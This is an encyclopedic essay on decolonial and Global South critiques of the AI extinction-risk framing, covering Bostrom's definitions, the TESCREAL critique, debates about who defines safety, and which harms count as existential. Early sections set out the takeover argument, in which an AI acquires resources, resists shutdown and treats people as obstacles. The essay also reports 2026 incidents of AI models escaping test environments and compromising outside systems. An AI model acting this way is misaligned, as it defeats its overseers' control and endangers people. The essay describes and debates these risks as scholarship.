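# Decolonial and Global South critiques of the AI existential risk framing

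## What the existential risk framing says, and who disputes it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Since 2023, many leading AI researchers and company heads have said publicly that they take this possibility seriously. The existential risk framing is the further view that extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, should be a leading concern of AI policy.

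Some people reject that view because they find the danger far-fetched, but decolonial and Global South critics mostly object on other grounds. These scholars, journalists, workers' groups and civil society networks argue that talk of extinction presents the fears of a Western elite as the fears of humanity, and hides that the AI industry takes data, labour and minerals from poorer countries. Other researchers in those countries disagree, and some want more work on catastrophic AI risk.

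### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk kills its targets or permanently cripples them. Genocide is terminal but local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

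The second half of that definition covers disasters that some people survive. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich would be horrible but endurable if it lasted a decade, since humanity could eventually recover, but would presumably count as existential if it never ended. He also uses "risk" in a subjective sense, so he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. A defender of the framing therefore needs to show only that nobody can yet confidently rule out that AI could kill everyone.

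In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom changed the wording to "premature extinction" and to the loss of potential for "desirable" development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the first change by noting that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. The word "desirable" is more contentious because somebody has to decide which futures are desirable, and much of the decolonial critique is about who has made that decision.

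In the same paper, Bostrom gives a rule for setting priorities, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He reasons that such a catastrophe destroys everything later generations would have had, so even a small cut in its probability can outweigh very large benefits to people alive now. Without some weighting of this kind, extinction would be one of many possible effects of AI.

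In 2002 Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his rough ranking of sudden extinction scenarios, behind nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. The argument is that developers give a system a goal, or train it towards one, that is not quite what they meant, and the system becomes better than people at planning and engineering. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interruptions, so the system acquires resources, resists shutdown and treats people who try to stop it as obstacles. It needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this. Bostrom's example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. AI could also lead to disaster while under human control. According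 to Semafor, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists repression by autocratic states and bioweapons made by individuals alongside AI seizing power for itself.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, during the excitement over ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement that critics of the framing cite most often. In one sentence, its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the notable signatories: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning;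 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and professors from Chinese universities. No leader of Meta signed.

Two details of the press release are relevant to the later dispute. As evidence of growing public concern, the organisers cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future. They also said it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing around the world, so they did not ask anyone to choose between present and future dangers, whatever effect their campaign had.

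By autumn 2026, the warnings gave shorter timelines. In September, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that well-known AI figures had backed the warning. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In October, after AI models had escaped their test environments and compromised outside systems, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

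Many people dispute the danger itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter, and CNA reports his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results. They found bold claims with little support and much loose talk of machines becoming sentient or, in one case, aware of their own mortality, but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

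That review is good evidence about the journals it covers and weaker evidence about the argument. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but their review excludes them. The argument sketched above doesn't require sentience, so papers that rely on sentience are easy to criticize. The review's search was also run in September 2024, well before the incidents that prompted the October letter.

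Most of what decolonial critics say does not depend on the probability of disaster. Someone could think extinction is quite likely and still agree that the wrong people have been defining the problem.

### "Global South" and coloniality

"Global South" here means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some authors prefer "majority world" or "Global Majority", which can cover a different set of countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the Global Majority partly by economic marginalisation and partly by race, meaning that outsiders have come to treat the populations of these countries as ethnic minorities.

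The term "Global South" is convenient but hides many differences. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) gives the best short account of them. Png, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, keeps the term because it helps people in very different places act together, but she warns that Southern countries differ in their political systems, levels of development and interests, and that their views of AI range from hope of leapfrogging older stages of development to fear of a new colonialism. Governments and citizens also disagree, so saying what a country wants can mean taking a side. When Kenya's government built a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission challenged it in court, arguing that it violated privacy and equality.

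Geography is also an unreliable guide to this dispute. Png points to poor and subjugated groups inside rich countries and to rich ones inside poor countries. China doesn't fit neatly on either side, because its AI companies and power to set standards rival those of the United States, but it was also invaded by Western governments. Some writers call its digital investments abroad neocolonial, while others see them as an alternative to Western domination. Nor do the critics all live in the South. Png wrote from Oxford, as Bostrom had. Chinasa Okolo runs an organisation in Washington, and Mubarak Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying in Illinois. Where they live doesn't make them wrong about Lagos or Nairobi, but it is inaccurate to attribute their views to the Global South as a whole, just as it is inaccurate to attribute the fears in the 2023 statement to all of humanity.

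Coloniality, a term associated with the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, refers to the hierarchies of power, labour and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule, including trade patterns, legal categories and the ranking of whose knowledge counts. In Png's example from privacy law, the government's Smart ID card reminds some South Africans of the population register that the apartheid state used to segregate them by race. An expert who considered only the privacy concerns of middle-class Europeans could inspect the card and miss what these South Africans fear.

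A decolonial critique traces a present arrangement to coloniality and tries to undo it. It differs from anti-imperialist argument, though the two often appear together, as they do in Png's paper. Decolonial argument is mainly about knowledge: who defines "harm", "risk" or "intelligence", and whose experience counts as expertise. Png argues, for instance, that the people AI harms should define and frame the problem, because officials and executives in Europe and North America are often too far from the harm to understand it. Anti-imperialist argument is mainly about ownership and state power. Png's paper notes, for example, that non-African telecom companies own most of Africa's undersea cables, fibre networks and data centres, that many African countries therefore keep sensitive data on servers abroad, and that patents make it expensive to adapt foreign technology.

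The remedies therefore differ. An anti-imperialist wants Southern states to own infrastructure, tax foreign platforms and bargain as a bloc. A decolonial critic may welcome all of this but find it insufficient, because a government that wins control of its people's data from Google can still deny that control to Indigenous peoples within its borders. For this reason, Png cites the Indigenous Data Sovereignty movement, which claims rights over data for communities, as a challenge to states.

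### Five claims

Critics of the existential risk framing often present their case as a single argument. It contains at least five claims:

1. The fear is parochial. A small group, mostly in rich Western countries, has taken its own worries for everyone's. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are the best-known speakers here; they trace the worry to a family of futurist movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism.
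2. The definition leaves out harms to particular peoples. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes the point against Bostrom's grid: genocide cannot be an existential risk on his definition, because it strikes one people and not the whole species.
3. Companies build AI by colonial extraction of data, labour and minerals. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias speak for this claim, as do Shakir Mohamed, Png and William Isaac.
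4. Talk of extinction hides this extraction, along with other harm that AI does now. This is the distraction claim, and Bareis and colleagues give a recent academic version of it.
5. Global AI governance should therefore change its priorities. Png and Okolo and Raji argue for this, and governments now have a forum for such demands in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Some authors make several of these claims together, as Singh and Vale do in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. The claims are best considered separately, because each needs its own evidence and a reader can accept some and reject others.

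If surveys showed that people in India or Nigeria feared extinction from AI as much as people in California do, it would be harder to call the fear parochial, but Bostrom's grid would still put genocide in a lesser category. If only Californians were afraid, they might still be right. The people who worried about igniting the atmosphere were a tiny and unrepresentative group, which had no bearing on whether air can burn that way. A fear's origin is a reason to check it against other people's knowledge and to doubt anyone who claims to speak for the species, but it is weak evidence about how probable the event is.

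Either of the claims about extraction and distraction could just as easily be true without the other. A company could underpay workers in Nairobi for labelling training data while newspapers covered the matter at length, even in the same week as an extinction warning. The extraction would then be real but not hidden. Or the warnings could draw attention away from a problem with no colonial history, such as faulty software in an American welfare office, and the distraction claim would be true whether or not the claim about data colonialism was. Researchers can test the extraction claim through fieldwork in mines and workplaces, together with a historical argument about whether "colonial" is the right word for what they find. Testing the distraction claim requires counting news stories, research money and laws.

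The claim about priorities differs from the other four because it is a recommendation, and evidence for the others is not enough to establish it. Even if the fear is parochial, the definition too narrow, the supply chain colonial and the public distracted, the chance of extinction within ten years could still be above 10 percent. Extinction would kill people in Malawi along with everyone else, so a government there would then have strong reasons to want the danger near the top of the agenda.

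The recommendation can also stand even if the rest of the argument fails. Okolo and Raji cite figures that put internet access in low-income countries at 27 percent of people, and Png cites a count in which Europe and North America account for 58 percent of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4 percent. A country in that position would have grounds to demand a larger say and different priorities even if no one had ever raised the risk of extinction.

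## Whose fears extinction warnings express

Critics who call the fear of AI extinction parochial argue that the people who issue the warnings belong to a small, wealthy and closely connected group. They say the group claims to speak for humanity, but its fears follow from its own place in the world and its own idea of a good future. They add that many other peoples have already lived through the kind of catastrophe the group imagines. An essay in Flux (2023) on AI news coverage describes the "dystopian fears" of some people as the histories and present lives of many others. If all of this is right, the warnings are a poor guide to what everyone else should worry about.

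### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the most detailed case about the group. Torres spent years inside it, working on existential risk. Gebru, whom Google dismissed in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, saw its donors become major funders of her field. In a 2024 paper, they ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to take on any intellectual task, as a goal that needs no defence. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they trace this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

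"TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism: the use of technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which emerged in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that AI will start to improve itself and quickly leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: in its modern form, the hope of colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
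- Rationalism: the project of making oneself as rational as possible.
- Effective Altruism: the use of data to decide where money and effort do the most good.
- Longtermism: the view that shaping the far future, and the lives of the vast numbers of people who might live in it, is a leading moral priority.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation, Torres explained that the acronym began as a convenience because the two of them kept having to list the same movements after the same names. Nick Bostrom, the typical case, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

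The lineage starts with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with desirable traits to have more children and discouraging everyone else. Some later eugenicists, among them the biologist Julian Huxley, wanted humanity to transcend itself. Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism", which Globaia's guide to the paper dates to 1957. Genetic engineering then made such changes seem possible in one generation instead of many, and modern transhumanism grew out of that hope. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics and see the plan to build a superior machine mind as part of it.

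Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures, press investigations into who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Their evidence that old prejudices survive consists largely of quotations and citations. For example, some longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ Gebru and Torres regard as racist. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres also cites an old message containing a racial slur that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom apologised for it, but Torres found the apology perfunctory. Gebru and Torres also name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz among the current and former billionaires who, by their account, have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies.

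The lineage is well supported for transhumanism but much less so for the other movements, which share members, donors and offices with transhumanism but don't all descend from it. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that the TESCREAL label attributes the worst views of any member to everyone. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and asks whether the label is informative. Gebru and Torres concede that many people working on AGI don't hold these views and don't know how close they are to people who do.

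The bundle also can't by itself explain the fear of extinction, because by Torres's own account it contains two camps that disagree about the risk. "Doomers" think that AGI will probably kill everyone, while "accelerationists" think the chance is low, and both want much the same future of digital minds spread through space. The bundle may explain why both camps are so sure that AI is the most important thing happening in the world. But not everyone who is afraid started out in the bundle. Torres regrets that computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the doomers later.

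### A good future with one author

Torres also objects to the future the group hopes for. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023), Torres writes that the group's literature contains "virtually zero consideration" of what the future should look like from non-Western perspectives. Torres's main example is "technological maturity", which Bostrom defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could achieve. Bostrom once defined an existential risk as anything that would stop humanity from reaching that state. Torres finds no mention of how Muslims, Afrofuturists, feminists or disabled people might picture a good future, and concludes that most of humanity would lose if the group's version came about.

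The best point in the TESCREAL argument is that a few philosophers decided what humanity's potential was for without consulting others, because this criticizes the idea itself rather than the people associated with it. But Torres reports an impression of the literature, not a count. It's also doubtful that the dream is peculiarly Western. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, reviewed 150 studies and found that people in Asia mostly see AI as a driver of economic growth and technological supremacy, which is fairly close to Bostrom's "technological maturity". And someone can worry about everyone dying without holding any view about humanity's potential or utopia.

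### Fear from the top of the hierarchy

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects who then worked at Microsoft, made a simpler argument in 2016 that does not depend on tracing the ancestry of ideas. In The New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, she called warnings about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were already building into software. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduces, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced bias, she argued, had more immediate threats. Around that time she made much the same point at SXSW, saying that technology that dominates people already exists.

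Crawford was guessing at motives, as her "perhaps" shows, but the guess is plausible. People whom the police, banks and welfare offices treat well have fewer everyday reasons to fear software, and so have more attention to spare for remote dangers. But this explains only who has time to worry, not whether the dangers are real. Comfortable people also had time to worry about asteroids and pandemics, and they were right about pandemics.

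Stephen Cave (2020), of the University of Cambridge, provides historical background for the guess in *The Problem with Intelligence*, which traces how Europeans used the idea of intelligence to decide who should rule. Aristotle held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. From the seventeenth century, European powers revived this argument to justify conquest, and they treated their better weapons and ships as proof of better minds. One influential Victorian cleric excused even the extermination of the Tasmanians on the grounds that "primitive peoples" had added nothing to human knowledge. Galton and the American psychologists who followed him then tried to quantify the ranking. During the First World War the psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom, though he later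 admitted that his analysis was baseless.

Cave suggests that after centuries of treating intelligence as a right to dominate, people expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them. Machine takeover can then be read as colonisation in reverse. In the standard story, a newcomer arrives with superior technology, takes the land and resources for its own projects, and treats the inhabitants as obstacles or raw material. Europeans did this to other people and justified it by their own supposed intelligence. A superintelligent machine would be the first thing able to use the same justification against them. On this reading, the fear reflects guilt about empire, and the imagined takeover differs from colonisation only in who the victims are.

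Reading extinction fears as a projection of colonial history is clever and probably helps explain why the story grips people, but it works less well as an objection to taking the risk seriously. If the fear is only a projection, the people who hold it must be assuming that intelligent beings want to dominate, as their ancestors did. The usual argument depends only on the premise that resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal. That premise may be wrong about real systems, but the history of colonialism doesn't make it wrong. The colonial comparison can also support the fear. The descendants of colonised peoples know better than anyone what can happen when a technologically stronger party arrives with its own plans, and they might reasonably worry more about superintelligence than Californians do.

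In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal argue that people imagine intelligent, professional and powerful machines as White because they associate those qualities with White people. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that, after centuries of linking intelligence with White Europeans, a culture asked to imagine an intelligent machine "imagines a White machine". The two also argue that such images erase people of colour from the imagined utopia, where White machines do the work, and could misdirect concern about AI. In a later commentary, *Race and AI*, they add that White characters and White-looking machines get a wide range of roles because Whiteness is taken to represent humanity in general, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones.

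All this is evidence about popular imagination. It is relevant to extinction warnings to the extent that the public interprets them through films, but less relevant to the technical argument, which applies equally to a program with no face or voice.

### Who signs and who worries

The discussion so far has mostly covered a few famous people, but the 2023 extinction statement gives a somewhat better view of the group. Of its best-known signatories, Altman and Amodei run companies in San Francisco, Hassabis runs one in London, and Hinton and Bengio made their names at Canadian universities. Professors from Chinese universities signed too, so "Western" doesn't quite describe the group. The signatories the organisers chose to put forward come mainly from places that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time), which most of the Global South does not build.

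The October 2026 letter on containment standards had signatories from 34 countries. It may be more global, but that count doesn't show whether scientists in the South were well represented. The European Union's 27 members, together with Britain, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also make 34. Judging representation would require the number of signatories from each country and some idea of whom the organisers asked. Even then, the signatures would show only that individual scientists agreed to sign, not that people in their countries share the fear.

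Opinion polls could show whether the wider public in the South shares the fear, but none of the critics above relies on one. Gebru and Torres studied texts and funding, Cave wrote a history, and Crawford described the people she heard speaking. The organisers of the 2023 statement also lacked evidence about world opinion, since the poll they cited covered only Americans.

Frimpong's review compares concerns about AI by region, but it covers publications in English from 2018 to 2023 and did not survey the public. It reports that worries in Western countries include job losses, privacy and existential risk, while people in Africa worry more about unemployment, dependence on foreign technology and "data colonialism". The review cites a book by the philosopher Bostrom for the claim that Westerners worry about existential risk. Using it as evidence of public fears is therefore circular, because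 critics of the extinction warnings object to treating a philosopher's views as those of the Western public.

A useful poll would put the same carefully worded question to people in, say, Lagos and London. A woman who expects a chatbot to take her job at a call centre would say yes if a pollster asked whether AI makes her nervous. She might also agree with the American poll's statement that AI threatens humanity's future, while thinking of unemployment or faked videos. Neither answer shows that she thinks AI could kill everyone. Someone else might think extinction possible but worry far more about the price of food. So the level of general worry in a Southern country would not show whether people there accept the existential risk framing.

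Some researchers outside the West share the concern, including the Chinese signatories and some in Africa. Neither the list of signatories nor Frimpong's review can show how common it is among the public in the South.

### What an idea's origin can show

Even if every claim about the group were true, it would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI won't cause extinction. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Cave explicitly avoids it. He writes that the ideological use of intelligence does not discredit the whole science of measuring it, and he takes no side on that science.

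Torres mostly avoids it as well, by separating two meanings of "existential risk". Torres thinks nobody should care about the technical sense, which includes the loss of a posthuman utopia, but says "Of course you should" care about the everyday sense of everyone dying, because you and your family would be among the dead. Torres still rejects the everyday version, because no one has given a believable account of how an AGI would kill everyone. The scenarios proposed in 2023 included mosquito-like robots and bacteria made of a diamond-like material. If doomers reply that a superintelligence could do things that look like magic to us, Torres answers that with magic anything could happen, including our survival. If they say that even a tiny chance matters when the stakes are so high, Torres answers that by the same logic you should never sneeze, in case it blew up the universe.

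These objections are to the argument itself, so their strength doesn't depend on where Bostrom comes from. The one about mechanism still has force, because the incidents behind the October 2026 letter are evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but not that a model would have a way to kill eight billion people. The sneezing comparison is less convincing than it was. The departing Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10 percent can be disputed, but it is alarming even without multiplying it by trillions of future people.

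The origins of a belief do count as evidence in one case, that of the 2023 statement. It is a single sentence with no argument, so anyone persuaded by it is relying on the judgement of the people who signed. Readers can fairly ask how the signatories reached that judgement, what they stand to gain, and whether they reached it independently. If most of them picked up the belief from the same few books and friends, a long list of signatures is little stronger evidence than a short one. Gebru and Torres's work on shared institutions and donors therefore gives readers a reason to discount the list, but not to discount an argument that anyone can check without knowing who thought of it.

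### Who gets to say what counts as safety

Even if the danger is real, someone still decides which dangers get research money and conference slots, and which are called "safety" issues. The origins of a fear matter much more to these decisions than to whether the danger is real, because people tend to look for the harms they know about. Gebru's complaint in the Truthdig conversation was largely about this. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her that Peter Thiel, speaking at an effective altruism conference, had called AI the most important thing to work on. She could ignore such people then, but she said they later became leading funders, and it became impossible to work in the field without dealing with them.

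In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva, who works in Brazil, and Serena Oduro, who works in New York, start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as the human being in general. They reason that if AI safety has inherited this habit, its researchers should rarely treat harm to Black people as a safety problem. To test this, they stated in advance which results would count against them, then used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025.

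Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Ethics papers rarely named them either (77 of 4,226), but at that rate about 40 safety papers would have.

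Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classified most research on biased language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Some researchers found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are meant to make models behave better, harm speakers of African American English, but still presented the problem as one of ethics. Because a safety measure causes this harm, it's hard to argue that the harm falls outside safety.

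Silva and Oduro conclude more broadly that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose harm is at stake and not how severe it is, but they did not measure severity. They also read only abstracts, so they would have missed discussions of race elsewhere in the papers, and they left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears. Their results also complicate the picture of a field preoccupied with extinction, because only 28 of the safety papers at these conferences, or 1.3 percent, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems that might resist, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Most were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

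The choice of vocabulary has more practical effect in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the findings that oblige a company to act. Silva and Oduro note that most of these frameworks have thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee, so one framework can evidently cover both kinds of harm.

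## Which harms count as existential

The thresholds in company safety frameworks reflect a judgment about how bad a harm must be to count as catastrophic. The threshold for "existential" comes mostly from Bostrom, and many critics think he set it in the wrong place, though they disagree about where it should be. Some would include the destruction of a single people, and others the slow ruin of livelihoods. One philosopher keeps Bostrom's threshold but thinks that many smaller harms could together reach it.

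### A bar that history has never reached

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that no event in recorded history has been both. The world wars, the enslavement of much of the world, the Black Death and AIDS do not count, because humanity as a whole survived them. Bostrom called such events tragic for the people they struck, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind. In a later paper, he printed a graph of world population and remarked that two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on it.

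The chapter objects that this is callous, but its more interesting argument is that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition. On this view, people who commit genocide want to eliminate some ways of being human for good and replace them with another, which would permanently limit what humanity can become.

Genocides aim to destroy a whole people more often than they achieve it, and Bostrom treats genocide as a local disaster because the rest of humanity survives. Still, when a people dies out, its language and everything its descendants would have done are permanently lost. Excluding genocide from existential risks requires holding that humanity's potential survives this loss more or less whole, as if other peoples could make up for the missing one. Bostrom's definition assumes this large claim about value without defending it.

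However, defining only some harms as existential does not by itself rank them above other harms. A doctor who uses the word "fatal" only for illnesses that kill isn't belittling blindness. In Bostrom's work the ranking comes from maxipok, the rule that puts avoiding existential catastrophe first and so gives lower priority to harms outside the category. A critic could therefore object to the rule without disputing the definition.

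The definition also affects what researchers read. In 2013 Bostrom complained that a database search had found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. A similar search run for the chapter in March 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. The chapter criticizes existential risk researchers for paying almost no attention to the work on genocide, although it is about how human beings set out to destroy one another.

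Some existential risk researchers share the critics' worry about the field's terms. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called on the field to diversify its definitions. Many researchers in the field already prefer the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which includes disasters that humanity survives.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Singh and Vale, then doctoral students at Edinburgh and Leiden, went further than asking for a lower threshold. In their essay for the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the social effects of AI, they argue that AI already creates hazards for people in the Global South as great and as morally significant as those Bostrom fears.

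Their main tool comes from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, write existential risk as a product of three factors:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake, for example, is a risk only where buildings that can collapse stand in an earthquake zone. The equation is a way of thinking rather than a calculation, since nobody has units for these quantities. Its point is that a small shock can bring down a fragile system, while a robust one might survive something much worse.

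Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by where they come from. Some exist because people need food and air. People create others by omission (no effective world body coordinates work on existential risks), by negligence (the world relies on a few staple crops) or on purpose (nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false). On this view, a superintelligent machine would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but one could happen without it. AI surveillance might help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents.

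Liu and colleagues accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid and only add slower, less dramatic routes to it. Singh and Vale instead use the equation to argue that societies differ in vulnerability and exposure, so a shock that one society absorbs may destroy another. They add that former colonies often have weaker safety nets and institutions. This is plausible, but they change what is at risk from humanity, as in the original equation, to the population of a region. Their conclusion depends on this change, and they don't argue for it.

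### Weapons, call centres and waste

Singh and Vale name three hazards. In the military one, rich countries develop partly autonomous weapons and use them mostly against people in poorer countries. Singh and Vale cite reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa since at least 2012, and a 2021 report to the UN Security Council that weapons able to "fire, forget and find" had been used in Libya against retreating forces and supply convoys.

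Human pilots flew the drones behind the earlier casualties, so those deaths provide a good deal of evidence about whom rich countries bomb but little about AI. Libya is a better example, though Singh and Vale cite a newspaper report whose headline says only that a drone "may" have acted on its own. All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier, so it can't show how much killing AI directs now.

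The economic hazard is that companies in rich countries will stop sending work abroad once machines can do it more cheaply. Call centres in the Philippines are the main example. Singh and Vale quote a trade estimate that companies used chatbots less than 10 percent of the time before the pandemic and almost 25 percent of the time by early 2021, and that the figure could reach 35 percent by the end of that year. They expect large numbers of people to lose their income and, with it, their means of survival.

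That prediction was still unconfirmed in February 2026, at least for India, which does a great deal of similar work. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of AI risks in India, lists a threat to repetitive IT jobs that would fall mainly on the growing middle class. But it classes a net loss of jobs across the whole economy as an outcome that economic models project and nobody can yet verify in present deployments.

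The third hazard is environmental damage from mining for AI hardware and dumping electronic waste in countries where regulators have little money or power to prevent it.

Each of these harms could ruin many lives. But a woman in Manila who loses her call-centre job is still alive, as are her children, and the Philippines could recover, perhaps painfully and with help. The essay does not show that the harm is as large as extinction. Singh and Vale might do better to argue that present harm deserves more weight than a catastrophe that may never come, but that argument is about how to rank risks and doesn't depend on calling the present harm existential.

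### Bostrom's own category

Singh and Vale's best argument uses Bostrom's own categories. He lists several ways for humanity to lose its potential, and one of them, "flawed realization", doesn't involve extinction. Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale propose that this category should include a future in which humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations in the process.

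They also object to Bostrom's idea of maturity. They read a failure to colonise other planets as just a failure to keep accumulating capital, a process they say is already impoverishing the South. They suspect that researchers favour superintelligence partly because, unlike a polluted river in a mining district, it is what the scholar Karin Kuhlemann calls a "sexy" risk: sudden, easy to picture, technological, and neatly within one academic field.

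Whether their proposal succeeds depends on the word "irremediably", because widespread misery that a later generation could end would not qualify. The idea of coloniality could help them more than they notice. It holds that hierarchies of power and labour have outlasted the empires that created them. If the people at the top also had machine workers and very good surveillance, they might no longer need the cooperation of anyone below them, and strikes, boycotts and revolts might stop working. A permanent order of that kind would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even without a rogue machine. Singh and Vale don't show that AI is leading to such an order, but a decolonial critic and a follower of Bostrom could both recognise the risk.

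### Worlds that have already ended

Some Indigenous scholars question whether the catastrophe lies in the future. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte objects to stories in which climate change suddenly interrupts a stable world. Drawing on Candis Callison's work, he lists the hardships that non-Indigenous people dread most, all of which Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonial rule: ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crash, drastic relocation and cultural disintegration.

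One of Whyte's examples is the removal of Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma in the nineteenth century, which put them in a different climate and ended many of their relationships with the plants and animals of their homeland. He writes that he and a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes have often discussed how, when colonial rule cuts a people off from a plant or animal they depend on, the loss is comparable to that species becoming extinct. He thinks his ancestors would have taken the present for dystopian science fiction. Their descendants have little power over the land around them, and most people in the United States have never heard of the Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi.

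Whyte writes about climate change, but his point also applies to stories of AI takeover, which also tend to begin in a normal present that a powerful newcomer disrupts. His ancestors experienced such a disruption long ago, when they met settlers who assumed that they already held title to the land and could make its laws. It continues for his ancestors' descendants today.

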